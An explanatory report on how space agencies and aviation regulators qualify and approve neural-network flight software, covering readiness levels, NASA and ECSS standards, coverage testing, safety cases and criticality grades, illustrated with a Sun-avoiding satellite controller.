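# Qualifying machine-learning software for flight: readiness levels, space hardware limits and the approval of onboard autonomy

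## How flight software is approved, and why learned software is different

Flight software runs on board a spacecraft or aircraft and helps operate it. It reads the sensors, works out the vehicle's position and orientation, and sends commands to thrusters, wheels, control surfaces and radios. Space agencies and aviation regulators want evidence before they let it fly. For decades, most of that evidence has consisted of a written requirement for each behaviour and readable code that engineers can match to the requirement and test.

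A learned component does not fit that form. It is a part of the software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. Engineers write the training program but not the rules for what the finished network does.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small satellite with a sensor that should point within 30 degrees of a chosen target and must stay at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The Sun's direction shifts as the satellite orbits, so the two aims sometimes conflict, and the satellite then has to give up the target. Hobbs and colleagues trained a neural network for this job and tested it in orbit.

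### Checking software against its requirements

Engineers divide the checking into verification and validation. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions* is the glossary to the software engineering rules that NASA (2022) put into force in March 2022. It defines verification as confirming that a product reflects its requirements ("you built it right") and validation as confirming that it fulfils its intended use ("you built the right thing"). On the satellite, engineers verify that the software keeps the sensor 45 degrees from the Sun and validate that 45 degrees is enough. If someone picked the wrong angle, the software could pass every verification test and still ruin the sensor.

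Verification relies on traceability between requirements and code. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, which reveals any requirements they overlooked. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, to find code that no requirement calls for. Unit tests check individual routines, and code coverage measures the percentage of the software that the tests have run. Safety-critical code must meet a stricter coverage measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

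Qualification means showing, by test and analysis, that an item meets its specification in its intended environment. For a flight computer, that environment includes launch vibration and radiation as well as correct input. Certification is a narrower, legal step in which an authority formally approves a product as meeting the applicable rules. A qualified item need not be certified, and most robotic spacecraft never are in the aviation sense.

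### Who gives the approval

NASA generally approves its own robotic spacecraft. A project goes through a series of reviews, and before each new phase an official called the Decision Authority judges whether it is ready to proceed, at what NASA (2013) called a Key Decision Point. For programs and the top category of projects, that official was NASA's Associate Administrator. NASA (2024) kept the arrangement in a later edition of its project rules, where approval to start building also commits the Decision Authority to the project's cost plan. NASA therefore both accepts the risk and pays for the spacecraft. For some software, NASA adds independent verification and validation by a body whose technical work, management and funding are separate from the developers'.

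European practice also leaves many decisions about machine learning to each project. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) reported that no space agency had yet finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own.

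Civil aircraft need a certificate from a regulator that neither builds nor owns them, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer must show that each system performs its intended function and that any failure has acceptably limited effects. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can incorporate AI.

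A space project therefore has more freedom to accept a risky experiment on a cheap satellite. That freedom is limited because a collision with another satellite leaves debris that endangers other spacecraft.

### Why missions want autonomy

Autonomy here means that the vehicle acts without waiting for a command from the ground. The clearest reason for it is distance. By New Space Economy's figures, a radio signal takes about 3 minutes and 2 seconds to reach Mars at the planet's minimum distance of 54.6 million kilometres, and about 22 minutes and 17 seconds at its maximum distance. A controller's correction can arrive only after signals have travelled both ways, which at maximum distance is more than 44 minutes after the event. When the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, the delay was about 11 minutes each way, and the rover carried out the whole landing sequence by itself.

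About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disturbs the radio signal so much that there is no usable link. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated how long the gap lasts for different radio sensitivities. If communication fails whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, the average gap is about 12 days; at 3 degrees it is nearly 20. Operators of robotic missions plan ahead, put the spacecraft into a safe mode and suspend operations. This works for a rover that can sit still for two weeks, but not for a spacecraft in the middle of a landing.

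Satellites near Earth have no such delay, but there are other reasons to give them autonomy. Hobbs and colleagues point to the workload of large constellations and to manoeuvres close to other spacecraft, which demand quick decisions. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) adds limited bandwidth, since a satellite can collect more data than it can send down.

Delay and limited bandwidth are reasons for a spacecraft to make some decisions on board, but not for using machine learning in particular, because engineers can automate those decisions in several ways.

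### Scripts, planners and learned components

The oldest way to automate a spacecraft's decisions is with a script or a set of if-then rules. For example, a rule might turn the solar panels to the Sun and contact Earth if the battery drops below a threshold. Engineers choose the response to each situation in advance, so these systems are weak in situations that nobody foresaw. ECSS notes that rule-based systems go back to the 1950s and that engineers can inspect, review and test them under the ordinary software standards.

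A planner avoids part of that problem. Engineers write a model of the spacecraft by hand, specifying which actions it can take, what each action needs and changes, and which conditions must always hold. The software then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal without breaking a condition. Lupu and colleagues list the Remote Agent as an early case. It used symbolic reasoning and planning to control Deep Space 1, a probe launched in 1998. In a planner for the example satellite, the Sun rule would be one readable condition in the model, which a reviewer could find and check. The reviewer could not check the plans in the same way, because no engineer has written them in advance. If the model lacks a condition, the search can return a plan that satisfies everything in the model and still harms the spacecraft.

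A learned component lacks even a hand-written model. The network takes in sensor readings or images and outputs a label, an estimate or a command, and training determines how it turns one into the other. ECSS describes an AI function as always one part of a larger system that also includes ordinary code and sometimes a planner.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values in it. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA technical memorandum, describe nodes arranged in layers, with links from each layer to the next. Every link has a weight and every node has a bias. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its link, adds the products together, adds its bias, and passes the total through an activation function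 *f*, which may be as simple as replacing negative totals with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. On the satellite, the first layer might receive the directions of the target and the Sun, along with the satellite's attitude and rate of turn. The last layer would give the direction to point next.

Training sets the weights and biases. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples that include the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They hold back other examples to test the result. Hobbs and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error over thousands to millions of simulated runs. A reward function scores each action, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. For the satellite, a reward function could add points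 for aiming close to the target and subtract points for coming within 45 degrees of the Sun.

Inference means running the trained network on new input to get an output. Training takes a powerful computer on the ground, while inference is quick and takes little computing power. According to Hobbs and colleagues, control networks from reinforcement learning usually have two to six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 32 to 512 nodes each. If every node links to every node in the next layer, the links between hidden layers alone carry 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights in the smallest of these networks and 5 × 512 × 512, or about 1.3 million, in the largest. These networks are tiny by the standards of commercial AI, but still far too large for anyone to read.

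### The Sun rule in code and in weights

In conventional software the Sun rule comes down to a little geometry. Let **p** be a vector of length one along the commanded direction of the sensor, and **s** a vector of length one towards the Sun. Their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.707. A larger dot product means a smaller angle, so the rule fits on one line:

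`if dot(p, s) > COS_45: reject_command()`

An engineer can write the requirement's number next to that line. Two tests cover most of what needs checking. The software must refuse a command at 44.9 degrees and accept one at 45.1 degrees. These tests can stand in for a vast number of others because anyone can read the code and see that the decision depends only on the angle, not on the target, the time of day or the satellite's spin.

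Reviewers can also see what is missing by reading the code. The line checks the sensor's final direction but not the path it takes to get there. If two permitted directions lie on opposite sides of the Sun, the shortest turn between them can sweep the sensor across it. A reviewer who notices this asks for an additional requirement, check and test to cover the path.

When a trained network replaces that code, the number 45 stays on the ground in the reward function. Even there, it is only a penalty weighed against the points for hitting the target, which is weaker than a prohibition. The software that flies is a list of weights, and the same weights are used to aim at the target and to avoid the Sun. The FAA describes the links between requirements and design as broken, because a large network may have thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no one can trace them to a higher-level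 requirement. ECSS draws the same conclusion about complex models and sees no sense in inspecting their code.

Engineers have to rely more on testing for the network, but testing works poorly there. If the network has ten inputs and engineers try only ten values of each, there are ten billion combinations, which would take about 116 days at a thousand tests a second. Ten values of an angle that covers a full circle are 36 degrees apart, which is far too coarse for a 45-degree limit. An engineer could see from the one-line check why untested cases would behave like the tested ones, but nobody can see that from the network's weights. Code coverage does not help much either, because the program runs nearly the same multiplications and additions whatever the input.

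The FAA expects conventional methods to work, perhaps with some adaptation, for the hardware and software that execute the network. Engineers can therefore verify that the flight computer reproduces the trained function faithfully, but this does not show whether the function keeps the sensor pointed away from the Sun.

Randomness only partly explains these difficulties for a network like this one, though people often blame it and ECSS emphasizes the "stochastic nature" of machine learning. Training involves chance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the trained network typically gives the same action for identical observations. An engineer can repeat a test and get the same answer, yet still know little about how the network will respond to a slightly different input.

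Existing test practices make the problem worse. Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional spacecraft testing concentrates on whether code runs correctly on the flight hardware, often using recorded data, so testers do not see how each decision changes the situation the software faces next. They also describe a "trust gap" in which operators require extensive testing before they trust autonomy, but will not allow that testing until they trust it.

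### Frozen and adaptive models

Everything so far assumes a frozen model, a learned component whose weights stay fixed after approval. An adaptive model is one whose weights or other parameters change during operation. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, and ECSS distinguishes offline from online learning. Usage varies, however. Agogino and colleagues use "online learning" for training that takes examples in sequence, which does not by itself mean that the weights will change in service.

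A frozen model doesn't change after testing, so reviewers can test the same network that will fly, though they may not be able to interpret it. Engineers can gather data in service, retrain the model on the ground and send up a replacement. The FAA treats each replacement as a new version that needs its own safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often engineers can update the model.

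An adaptive model keeps learning in operation, so there is no fixed version to approve. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of such a system and concludes that assurance has to cover the learning process itself. It regards adaptive systems as a research topic that may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

Spacecraft engineers have already begun training models in orbit. In 2025, Lupu and colleagues trained an image model on board a small satellite, using labels sent up from Earth, and then used the model to point the satellite at the Moon. Hobbs and colleagues expect most projects to train only on the ground for now, then add periodic updates, and later train in orbit. Training in orbit leaves little chance to test new weights before they take effect, so Hobbs and colleagues expect its safety to depend heavily on separate software that monitors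 the model and limits what it can do.

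## Technology readiness levels and what they measure for a trained model

Before project managers commit to a spacecraft design, they need to know whether each new technology will be ready in time. Space agencies rate each one with a technology readiness level (TRL), from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system that has worked on a real mission. According to ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), NASA started the scale in the 1970s to choose among competing technologies and had settled on nine levels by 1995. Other organisations adopted the scale but interpreted its levels differently, so in 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published a common version, ISO 16290. European space projects use it as ECSS-E-AS-11C.

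A score applies to one item at one moment in one stated environment. ECSS adds that no item can score higher than its least mature part. If a pointing system has a flight computer and reaction wheels at level 9 and a neural network at level 4, the whole system is at level 4.

### The nine levels

In NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's systems engineering rules, each level has one description for hardware and another for software. The table condenses them.

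| Level | Any technology | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, reported in research | Knowledge of the underlying mathematics |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | Basic principles in code, with experiments on synthetic data |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Limited functions, in separate components, that test key predictions |
| 4 | A component or rough working model in the laboratory | Key components that work together |
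| 5 | A component that works in a relevant environment | A complete end-to-end system that performs as predicted in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype system that works in a relevant environment | A prototype that handles full-scale, realistic problems |
| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment | All key functions, well integrated with operational systems, and most bugs gone |
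| 8 | The final system, qualified for flight | Thorough debugging, full documentation, complete verification and validation |
| 9 | The final system, after a successful mission | Successful operation, with continuing software support |

The software column is designed for code that people write, in which someone can find and correct a bug. To correct a network, engineers have to train it further, which may also change what it does in cases it used to get right.

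At readiness levels 4 through 8, NASA wants documented test results that agree with analytical predictions. Engineers can calculate how far a bracket will bend before they load it. For a neural network, the prediction comes from running the same network in a simulator. A match mostly confirms that the simulator resembles the spacecraft, since the network could make the same bad decision in both.

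NASA and ISO define technology readiness level (TRL) 7 differently. Under ISO 16290, an item can reach it on the ground if a model that fully reflects the flight design passes its tests with adequate margins. NASA requires a prototype that functions in the actual operational environment, which for most spacecraft technology means a flight. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim of "TRL 7" without knowing which scale the supplier used.

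### Relevant environments and the climb from level 5 to level 7

A relevant environment is the part of the operational environment that stresses the risky aspects of a technology. NASA gives the example of a six-metre space telescope, made of several petals, that must work at 30 kelvin. Cold is the main risk to the optics, so engineers make one-metre mirrors, test them on the ground at 30 kelvin and extrapolate the results to the full size.

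Engineers can use physics to decide which conditions matter for the mirror. For the Sun-avoiding controller, vacuum and vibration are probably irrelevant, while noisy attitude readings, delays and awkward positions of the Sun and target probably matter. Engineers can't confirm this by reading the network's weights, so they may leave an important condition out of the test environment and still award level 5.

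The next two levels cost more because a reduced-scale model, which is enough for level 5, is no longer sufficient. Level 6 requires a representative prototype, and level 7 requires either a full qualification campaign (ISO) or operation in the real environment (NASA). For software, ECSS expects the level 5 version to run on the real flight processor, and the level 6 version to have passed validation across its whole domain of use, with documentation suited to the criticality of the application. A small network may take little time to write and train, so most of the expense comes from producing this evidence.

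ECSS says that costs generally rise with each readiness level, but it gives no figures and warns against projecting effort linearly along the scale. It also describes a funding problem at levels 4 to 6, known as the valley of death. Research programmes tend to stop around level 4, whereas projects normally want level 6 before they begin detailed design, so a technology in between may go unfunded.

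### A readiness scale for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted the scale to trained models in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022). They considered NASA's process overkill for most products, but thought ordinary machine-learning teams moved too quickly from training a model to releasing it. Their Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels run from 0 to 9.

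Level 0 covers an idea and its mathematics. At level 1 researchers run small experiments on sample or synthetic data, and at level 2 they move to a simulated testbed and write formal requirements. At level 3 the team turns research code into a sound prototype, and at level 4 it tries the model on real data from the intended use. At level 5 researchers hand the model to product engineers as part of a larger capability, and at level 6 the team brings the code up to product quality.

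At level 7, engineers integrate the model with existing systems. They keep a fixed "golden" dataset for comparing successive versions, and use metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs when the correct output for a single case is unknown. On the example satellite, testers could rotate the target, the Sun and the satellite together and check that the commanded direction rotates with them. Level 8 includes running the model in shadow mode, where it receives live data but controls nothing. Level 9 is deployment, with monitoring for changes in the incoming data.

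These levels don't correspond to NASA's. Lavin and colleagues require real data at level 4, which is difficult for a spacecraft controller because recorded data from an earlier satellite cannot show how that satellite would have moved under the new controller's commands. Read strictly, this requirement would keep the controller at level 3 until it flew.

Each level ends in a review, and the panel grows as the work matures. The research lead reviews level 0 alone, engineers join at level 3, and at level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the system. Reviewers either pass the model or list the tasks that remain. After deployment, they repeat the review at regular intervals.

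A record called a TRL Card goes with the model from one review to the next. It lists the owners and reviewers, the versions of the code, model and data, and things developers often know but don't write down, such as assumptions, biases in the data and known difficult cases. A card for the Sun-avoiding controller would need to include the simulator version, the reward function and the range of Sun positions used in training. Without these, a later team could not tell whether the network's training covered the conditions of a new mission.

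Lavin and colleagues also plan for models to move back down the scale, which they call a switchback. This may happen when a team discovers a technical gap or reviewers send a component back. The process also has fixed return routes, from level 4 to level 2 for more research and from level 9 to level 4 for improvements after deployment. A switchback is stricter than retraining and carrying on because it lowers the model's readiness level and requires the model to pass the intervening reviews again.

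Lavin and colleagues applied the process to visual inspection of metal surfaces and brain tissue, a recycling app, particle physics simulators, medical diagnosis and a network of meteor cameras. The cameras come closest to space work because NASA set up the project, but they are on the ground. At the level 4 review, a panel of scientists, engineers and product managers helped the camera team deal with unbalanced data. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have missed the solution without the panel.

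That may be true, but they report no comparison with similar teams that worked without the process. Their cases show that people can follow it in quite different fields, but not how much it improves the results. In *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 medical review, two reviewers independently scored published studies on a readiness scale adapted for machine learning. This shows that outsiders can use such a scale to assess published work, but the review did not test whether teams that follow one build better systems.

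### Scoring the Sun-avoiding controller

Hobbs and colleagues describe their tests as a progression through readiness levels but don't assign a level to each stage. The NASA and ECSS definitions suggest approximate levels.

In simulation, the network and the satellite are both programs on an ordinary computer. A network tested only this way is at readiness level 3, because the test gives evidence for the critical function without integrating the network into a larger system. A thousand more simulated runs would strengthen this evidence but would not raise the level.

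A network reaches level 4 with a processor-in-the-loop test, in which it runs on the flight processor while a simulator supplies the satellite's motion. An assessor could argue for level 5 on NASA's wording, but ECSS requires an end-to-end test at that level, and this test doesn't include the control board or wheels.

A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real control boards, sensors or actuators. Hobbs and colleagues used a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove reaction wheels. This kind of test justifies level 5 and arguably NASA's level 6. ECSS's level 6 would require validation over the whole domain of use, far more than a short series of tests can provide.

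The controller then flew on a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions. NASA lists in-space technology demonstrations among its examples of level 7. Level 9 would require service on an operational mission. Under the ISO scale, even level 7 is uncertain, because a flight does not replace qualification evidence. ECSS warns that educational CubeSats usually lack the evidence for level 6 or 7. The same reasoning applies to any experimental flight with little documentation, so a network could work perfectly in orbit and still be at level 5 in Europe.

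### What survives a change

Engineers like to reuse items with flight heritage, a record of successful operation in space. ECSS lets an unmodified product keep its readiness level if the new conditions are no more severe than the old ones. Modified products need a new assessment, which usually puts them between level 4 and level 6.

Suppose the team retrains the controller for the same satellite. Under ECSS's rules for reusable software, changing the source code cancels the earlier score and probably returns the software to level 4 or 5, but changing the configuration does not. The guidelines do not mention weights. A literal reading would class a file of weights as configuration, so the retrained network would keep its score even though its behaviour might have changed on every input. It makes more sense to treat the weights as source code, since they do the same job as source code in a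 conventional program.

The retrained controller then drops to level 4 or 5, but the team can reuse much of its earlier work. If the layers are the same size, the network does the same amount of arithmetic, so the earlier tests of timing, memory and interfaces should still hold. The team also keeps the simulator and test rigs and can repeat the ground tests fairly quickly, but the new weights have no flight heritage. Lavin and colleagues would also send the new version back, although they are inconsistent about how far. In one place they return any changed deployed system to level 7 or earlier, and in another their fixed route leads to level 4. The difference matters because only the return to level 4 repeats the trial on real data.

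A trained model can drop to a lower readiness level when it moves to a different satellite, even if its weights are unchanged. ECSS normally reassigns an unmodified product to level 6 if its earlier qualification was less severe than, or different from, what the new project requires. If the new conditions fall outside the relevant environment of the old tests, the maximum is level 4. That limit probably applies when the new satellite turns more slowly. During processor-in-the-loop tests, Hobbs and colleagues had to send commands less often so that the spacecraft could settle between manoeuvres, and a heavier spacecraft might need even longer to settle.

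The effect of a new sensor depends on which sensor changes. If the new payload camera must stay 60 degrees from the Sun instead of 45, the old network has learned the wrong rule and the team must retrain it. If the new part is an attitude sensor, the requirement stays the same but the network receives readings with different errors. These readings may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train and test the model. Lavin and colleagues describe a comparable case in which a vision algorithm works only with a certain class of camera, but the final product has a cheaper camera. They send the algorithm from level 6 back to level 3.

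Conventional code can also lose its readiness level in these situations, but an engineer can change a value in the Sun check from 45 to 60 and show that the rest of the program is unaffected.

### Where it worked and how often it fails

A readiness level records where a technology has worked but gives very little information about how often it fails. NASA's success criterion for level 9 is documented results from mission operations, with no minimum number of hours or decisions. ECSS allows assessors to consider the length of operation only as additional information. Two controllers could therefore both be at level 9 even if one made dangerous mistakes a hundred times as often as the other.

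Passing tests under some conditions is weaker evidence of how a network will perform under others than it is for most hardware. Engineers shake a bracket harder than the launch will, so they have good reason to expect it to survive gentler shaking. Test cases for a network can't be dependably ranked from easy to hard in this way, and a controller that works when the Sun is 50 degrees from the target might still fail at 70. Hobbs and colleagues ran only eight hardware-in-the-loop tests before the flight, so they could easily have missed a rare failure.

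Defenders of the scale can reply that it is meant to manage development risk, and agencies use it that way. Under NASA's guidance on technology assessment, the results inform cost and schedule plans and the choice of fallback options. In European projects, managers stop using TRLs after the preliminary design review and track immature technologies on a separate list of critical items. ECSS also grades the consequences of software failure independently of readiness. Development risk is a real problem, too. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that immature technologies have delayed government programmes and raised their costs.

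The reply is sound as long as people use the score only for planning. But commercial customers often want technology at level 7 or above before they invite bids, which makes it easy to treat a high score as proof of reliability. With conventional software, a sceptical buyer can also ask for the code review and coverage results. Much less of that evidence exists for a network, so the buyer may rely more on the score. Lavin and colleagues do account for failure in their process by multiplying its probability by the component's importance, scored from 1 to 10, but the team still has to find the probability, which is the difficult part.

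### The trust gap

NASA's readiness level 7 requires operation in the real environment, but an operator may refuse to hand over a spacecraft to software that has not already been proven there. Hobbs and colleagues call this the "trust gap" and credit the idea to a 2023 paper that proposed separate readiness levels for trusted autonomy in space.

A well-funded team with a finished controller can still fail to get permission to use it. This trust gap differs from the valley of death, which is mainly a funding problem. Retraining can reopen the trust gap, since the operator has to decide whether to extend its trust in the old weights to the new ones.

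Hobbs and colleagues try to narrow this gap in two ways. More realistic ground tests give the operator evidence before the flight, and separate software that blocks or alters unsafe commands limits the damage if that evidence is wrong. The choice of task also helps. Early experiments have concentrated on attitude control, partly because it is easier to learn. Mistakes in attitude control are also less dangerous, because a satellite that points badly may lose power or its radio link for a while, but a thruster error may cause a collision.

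## What NASA and ESA standards ask of learned software

A project that plans to fly a network must also deal with its agency's software standards, whatever readiness level the network has reached. NASA's software engineering rules are in NPR 7150.2D, which expires on 8 March 2027. European Space Agency (ESA) projects use the ECSS standards. Both sets are designed for code that people write and can read. NASA and ECSS have since published guidance on machine learning, but guidance has less force than a standard, and the two conflict in places.

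### How NASA sorts its software

NASA sorts software into six classes. Class A is for spacecraft that carry people, and Class B is for other spacecraft and large aircraft. Class C covers mission support software, other aircraft and major research facilities. Class D is for research and technology software, Class E for early design concepts, and Class F for office computing. The project manager chooses the class based on factors such as how much people depend on the software and how much NASA has invested in the system. The engineering and assurance authorities must agree.

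The class determines which requirements apply. In Classes A to C, for example, but not in Class D, engineers must trace each part of the software design to the code that implements it. A neural network breaks this link, among others, so a learned controller meets fewer formal obstacles as a research experiment than as the main controller of a science spacecraft, even if the weights are identical.

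Separately from the class, the project manager and the safety organisation decide whether each component is safety-critical. A component is roughly safety-critical if it contributes to a hazard, controls one, or commands a hazardous operation.

Safety-critical and mission-critical software must meet twelve requirements, including starting in a known safe state, rejecting commands that arrive in a hazardous order, checking its inputs and outputs, and detecting unintended changes to its memory. Engineers can meet most of these with ordinary code around the neural network. The requirement that no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard limits the network more directly. If one bad output could fire a thruster towards another spacecraft, the design breaks this rule, however rarely the network makes mistakes. Engineers have to put another check between the network and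 the thruster.

For safety-critical code, SWE-219 requires 100 percent MC/DC coverage, and SWE-220 limits cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, to 15.

### What full coverage means for ordinary code

MC/DC applies to decisions, the points where a program chooses what to do next. Each condition in a decision must be tested as both true and false while the other conditions stay the same, and the change must alter the outcome.

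Suppose that the Sun matters only when the sensor's shutter is open. The check then has two conditions:

`if dot(p, s) > COS_45 and shutter_open: reject_command()`

Three tests are enough. In the first, the sensor points too close to the Sun and the shutter is open, so the software should reject the command. The second test changes only the angle from the first, and the third changes only the shutter. The software should accept the command in both. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the software would fail the second test. The number of tests avoided grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

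The method works because this code's decisions determine its behaviour. Once testers have exercised each decision, little unexpected behaviour remains.

### A faulty network with full coverage

Now consider a very small network that does the same job, leaving out the shutter. Its only input is the angle in degrees between the commanded direction and the Sun. It should accept commands above 45 degrees and reject all others. Suppose training has produced two hidden nodes, *a* and *b*, with these weights:

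a = max(0, angle − 40)

b = max(0, 20 − angle)

score = a + b − 5

The program accepts the command if the score is above zero. Four inputs give these results:

| Angle | a | b | Score | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 20 | 0 | 15 | Accept | Yes |
| 30° | 0 | 0 | −5 | Reject | Yes |
| 18° | 0 | 2 | −3 | Reject | Yes |
| 10° | 0 | 10 | 5 | Accept | No |

Apart from its loops, the program contains two decisions: whether a node's total is above zero, in a routine that both nodes share, and whether the final score is above zero. The tests at 60 and 30 degrees give correct answers and exercise both outcomes of each decision, which is 100 percent MC/DC coverage. But the network will still accept a command that points the sensor 10 degrees from the Sun.

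An engineer could repair the network by multiplying *b* by zero when adding up the score. This would change neither the program nor its coverage, because the fault is in a number and coverage counts only decisions. The complexity limit is just as easy to meet. Three nested loops and two decisions give a complexity of 6, even if the network has a billion weights.

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, Topic 8.25 in NASA's software engineering handbook, says that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks. For SWE-219, it asks projects to show that each component of the network affects the output.

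This test is better because the first two inputs leave *b* at zero, so the tester has to find an input that activates it. At 18 degrees, *b* raises the score from −5 to −3, and the tester has now seen both nodes on, off and affecting the score. All three answers are correct, so the test still misses the fault. Trying 10 degrees instead would have caught it, so the stricter measure at least directs the tester to the right region. But finding the fault depends on luck, and more so in bigger networks. Two hidden layers of 32 nodes each can have up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) combinations of nodes on and off, and switching every node on and off once tests almost none of them.

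NASA's rules require a waiver from the technical authority, with a written rationale, for any coverage below 100 percent. For a neural network, the waiver might well be more useful than full coverage, because someone would have to explain what other evidence there is.

### The advice in Topic 8.25

Topic 8.25 recommends that projects limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case and risk controls. NASA also tells software managers that there is "no provable means" yet of certifying AI for safety-critical roles, and that they must maintain human oversight and independent verification.

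The same page then says managers can use AI as safety-critical code. The project has to prepare and vet a plan for developing, training and testing the AI. It also has to explain why a safety-critical application needs AI and whether the AI will act without other checks.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because an official can accept a risk without proof that the system is safe, as space agencies do at every launch. The page does not specify how much evidence is enough, or which official is the appropriate authority for a given use, so two NASA projects with similar networks could get different decisions.

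NASA lists six documents as the minimum evidence:

- an assessment of whether AI suits the task
- an evaluation plan with benchmarks, both for the laboratory and for operation
- reports on the origin and quality of the data
- a safety case
- an analysis of security threats, with the results of simulated attacks
- a plan for replacing the model or its supplier, with defined interfaces between components

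Much of the surrounding advice is about large language models, such as how to protect them from hidden instructions in the text they read, and little of it matters for a network that turns a satellite. Other parts are more relevant. NASA warns that training on simulated data compounds errors, because the network approximates a simulation that is itself an approximation. This applies to any controller that learns in a simulator. NASA also asks for validation data that is separate from both the training and test sets.

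Some of the advice is hard to follow in space. Human oversight can mean that a person approves each action, or that a person watches and can step in. Neither is possible during a landing on Mars because the communication delay is too long. NASA also connects Topic 8.25 to its requirement that projects verify automatically generated code by the same standards as handwritten code. That requirement makes sense when a tool turns a readable diagram into a program, but a trained network isn't generated from such a diagram.

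### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. NASA wants it to cover the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. NASA also wants officials to review it at the Key Decision Points. Topic 8.25 contains no worked example.

Researchers at the University of York have produced a six-stage method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). They applied it to small satellites that look for wildfires in their own images and send alerts to the ground. The hazards include missing a fire and reporting the wrong location.

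In the first stage, engineers describe what the network does within the larger system and how it could contribute to each hazard. In the second, they turn this into requirements for the network. Suppose a fire service needs the satellites to find 99 percent of fires within two passes. If misses on the two passes are independent, a network that finds 90 percent of fires on each pass is enough, because the chance of two misses is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But cloud or thick smoke that hides a fire from the first satellite may well hide it from the second, so the engineers must either give evidence of independence or require a higher detection rate on each pass.

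In the third stage, engineers have to show that the image data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For wildfires, they would want night scenes, different seasons and types of land, and things that could be mistaken for fires, such as sunlight reflected off metal roofs. In the fourth, they train the model and explain why they chose that kind. In the fifth, testers verify the model on data that the developers did not use. The sixth stage is deployment. The network has to work with the real camera and processor, and engineers must decide what happens when an image falls outside the operating domain.

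A reviewer can challenge a particular step, which a single accuracy figure does not allow. Someone who knows about smoke but not neural networks can question whether the two passes are independent. The weakness is that if nobody thinks of a hazard in the first stage, the requirements, data and tests will probably leave it out too, and the case will still look complete.

### Criticality categories in Europe

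European projects grade each piece of software from A to D, based on the worst outcome a failure could cause and whether something else would prevent that outcome. The standards call this safeguard a compensating provision. It can be hardware, other software or a procedure that people carry out.

| Worst effect of a failure | No backup | Qualified backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a death | A | B |
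| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major, such as a badly degraded mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | D |

A backup lowers the software's grade by one step, and a second backup does not lower it further. If the backup is also software, it has to meet the grade that the protected software would have had without it.

When a cargo spacecraft docks with a crewed space station, for example, a network may estimate the distance to the station from camera images, and the guidance software may use that estimate to decide when to brake. A bad estimate could cause a collision and kill people, so the network is in category A if it has no backup.

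The designers then add a laser rangefinder and a short conventional program. If the spacecraft is too close for its speed, the program overrides the network and fires the thrusters to back away. The network moves to category B, and the program is now in category A. The project still has to do category A work, but only on a small piece of readable code.

The designers also have to show that the backup acts in time. Suppose the spacecraft approaches at 0.1 metres per second, the program needs 5 seconds to confirm the danger, and the thrusters reduce the speed by 0.01 metres per second every second. The spacecraft travels half a metre before the thrusters fire and another half a metre while stopping, so the program must start reacting at least 1 metre from the station. At 0.3 metres per second, the distance is 6 metres. A backup that justifies category B at 0.1 metres per second may therefore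 not justify it at 0.3.

The backup also must not share the network's weaknesses. Glare that disrupts the network would also disrupt a second program using the same camera, which is why the example has a rangefinder. ECSS calls such safeguards safety cages.

A mistake would be less serious on the Sun-avoiding satellite. If it could ruin the only sensor and end the mission, the network is in category B, or in category C if the satellite has a separate Sun check.

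### The ECSS machine learning handbook

The ECSS machine learning handbook of November 2024 covers software in categories B, C and D, but not category A, which it describes as life-critical. In the docking example, the handbook covers the network only after the designers add the rangefinder.

Airbus led the working group, which according to ECSS also included ESA, the French and German space agencies, ArianeGroup, MathWorks and Spacebel. A public review in 2023 drew 180 comments. The group concluded that projects cannot verify and validate machine learning for critical applications with the standard requirements, because those requirements suit deterministic control software. ECSS therefore advises projects to apply the software standards as far as possible and drop activities when the material they need does not exist.

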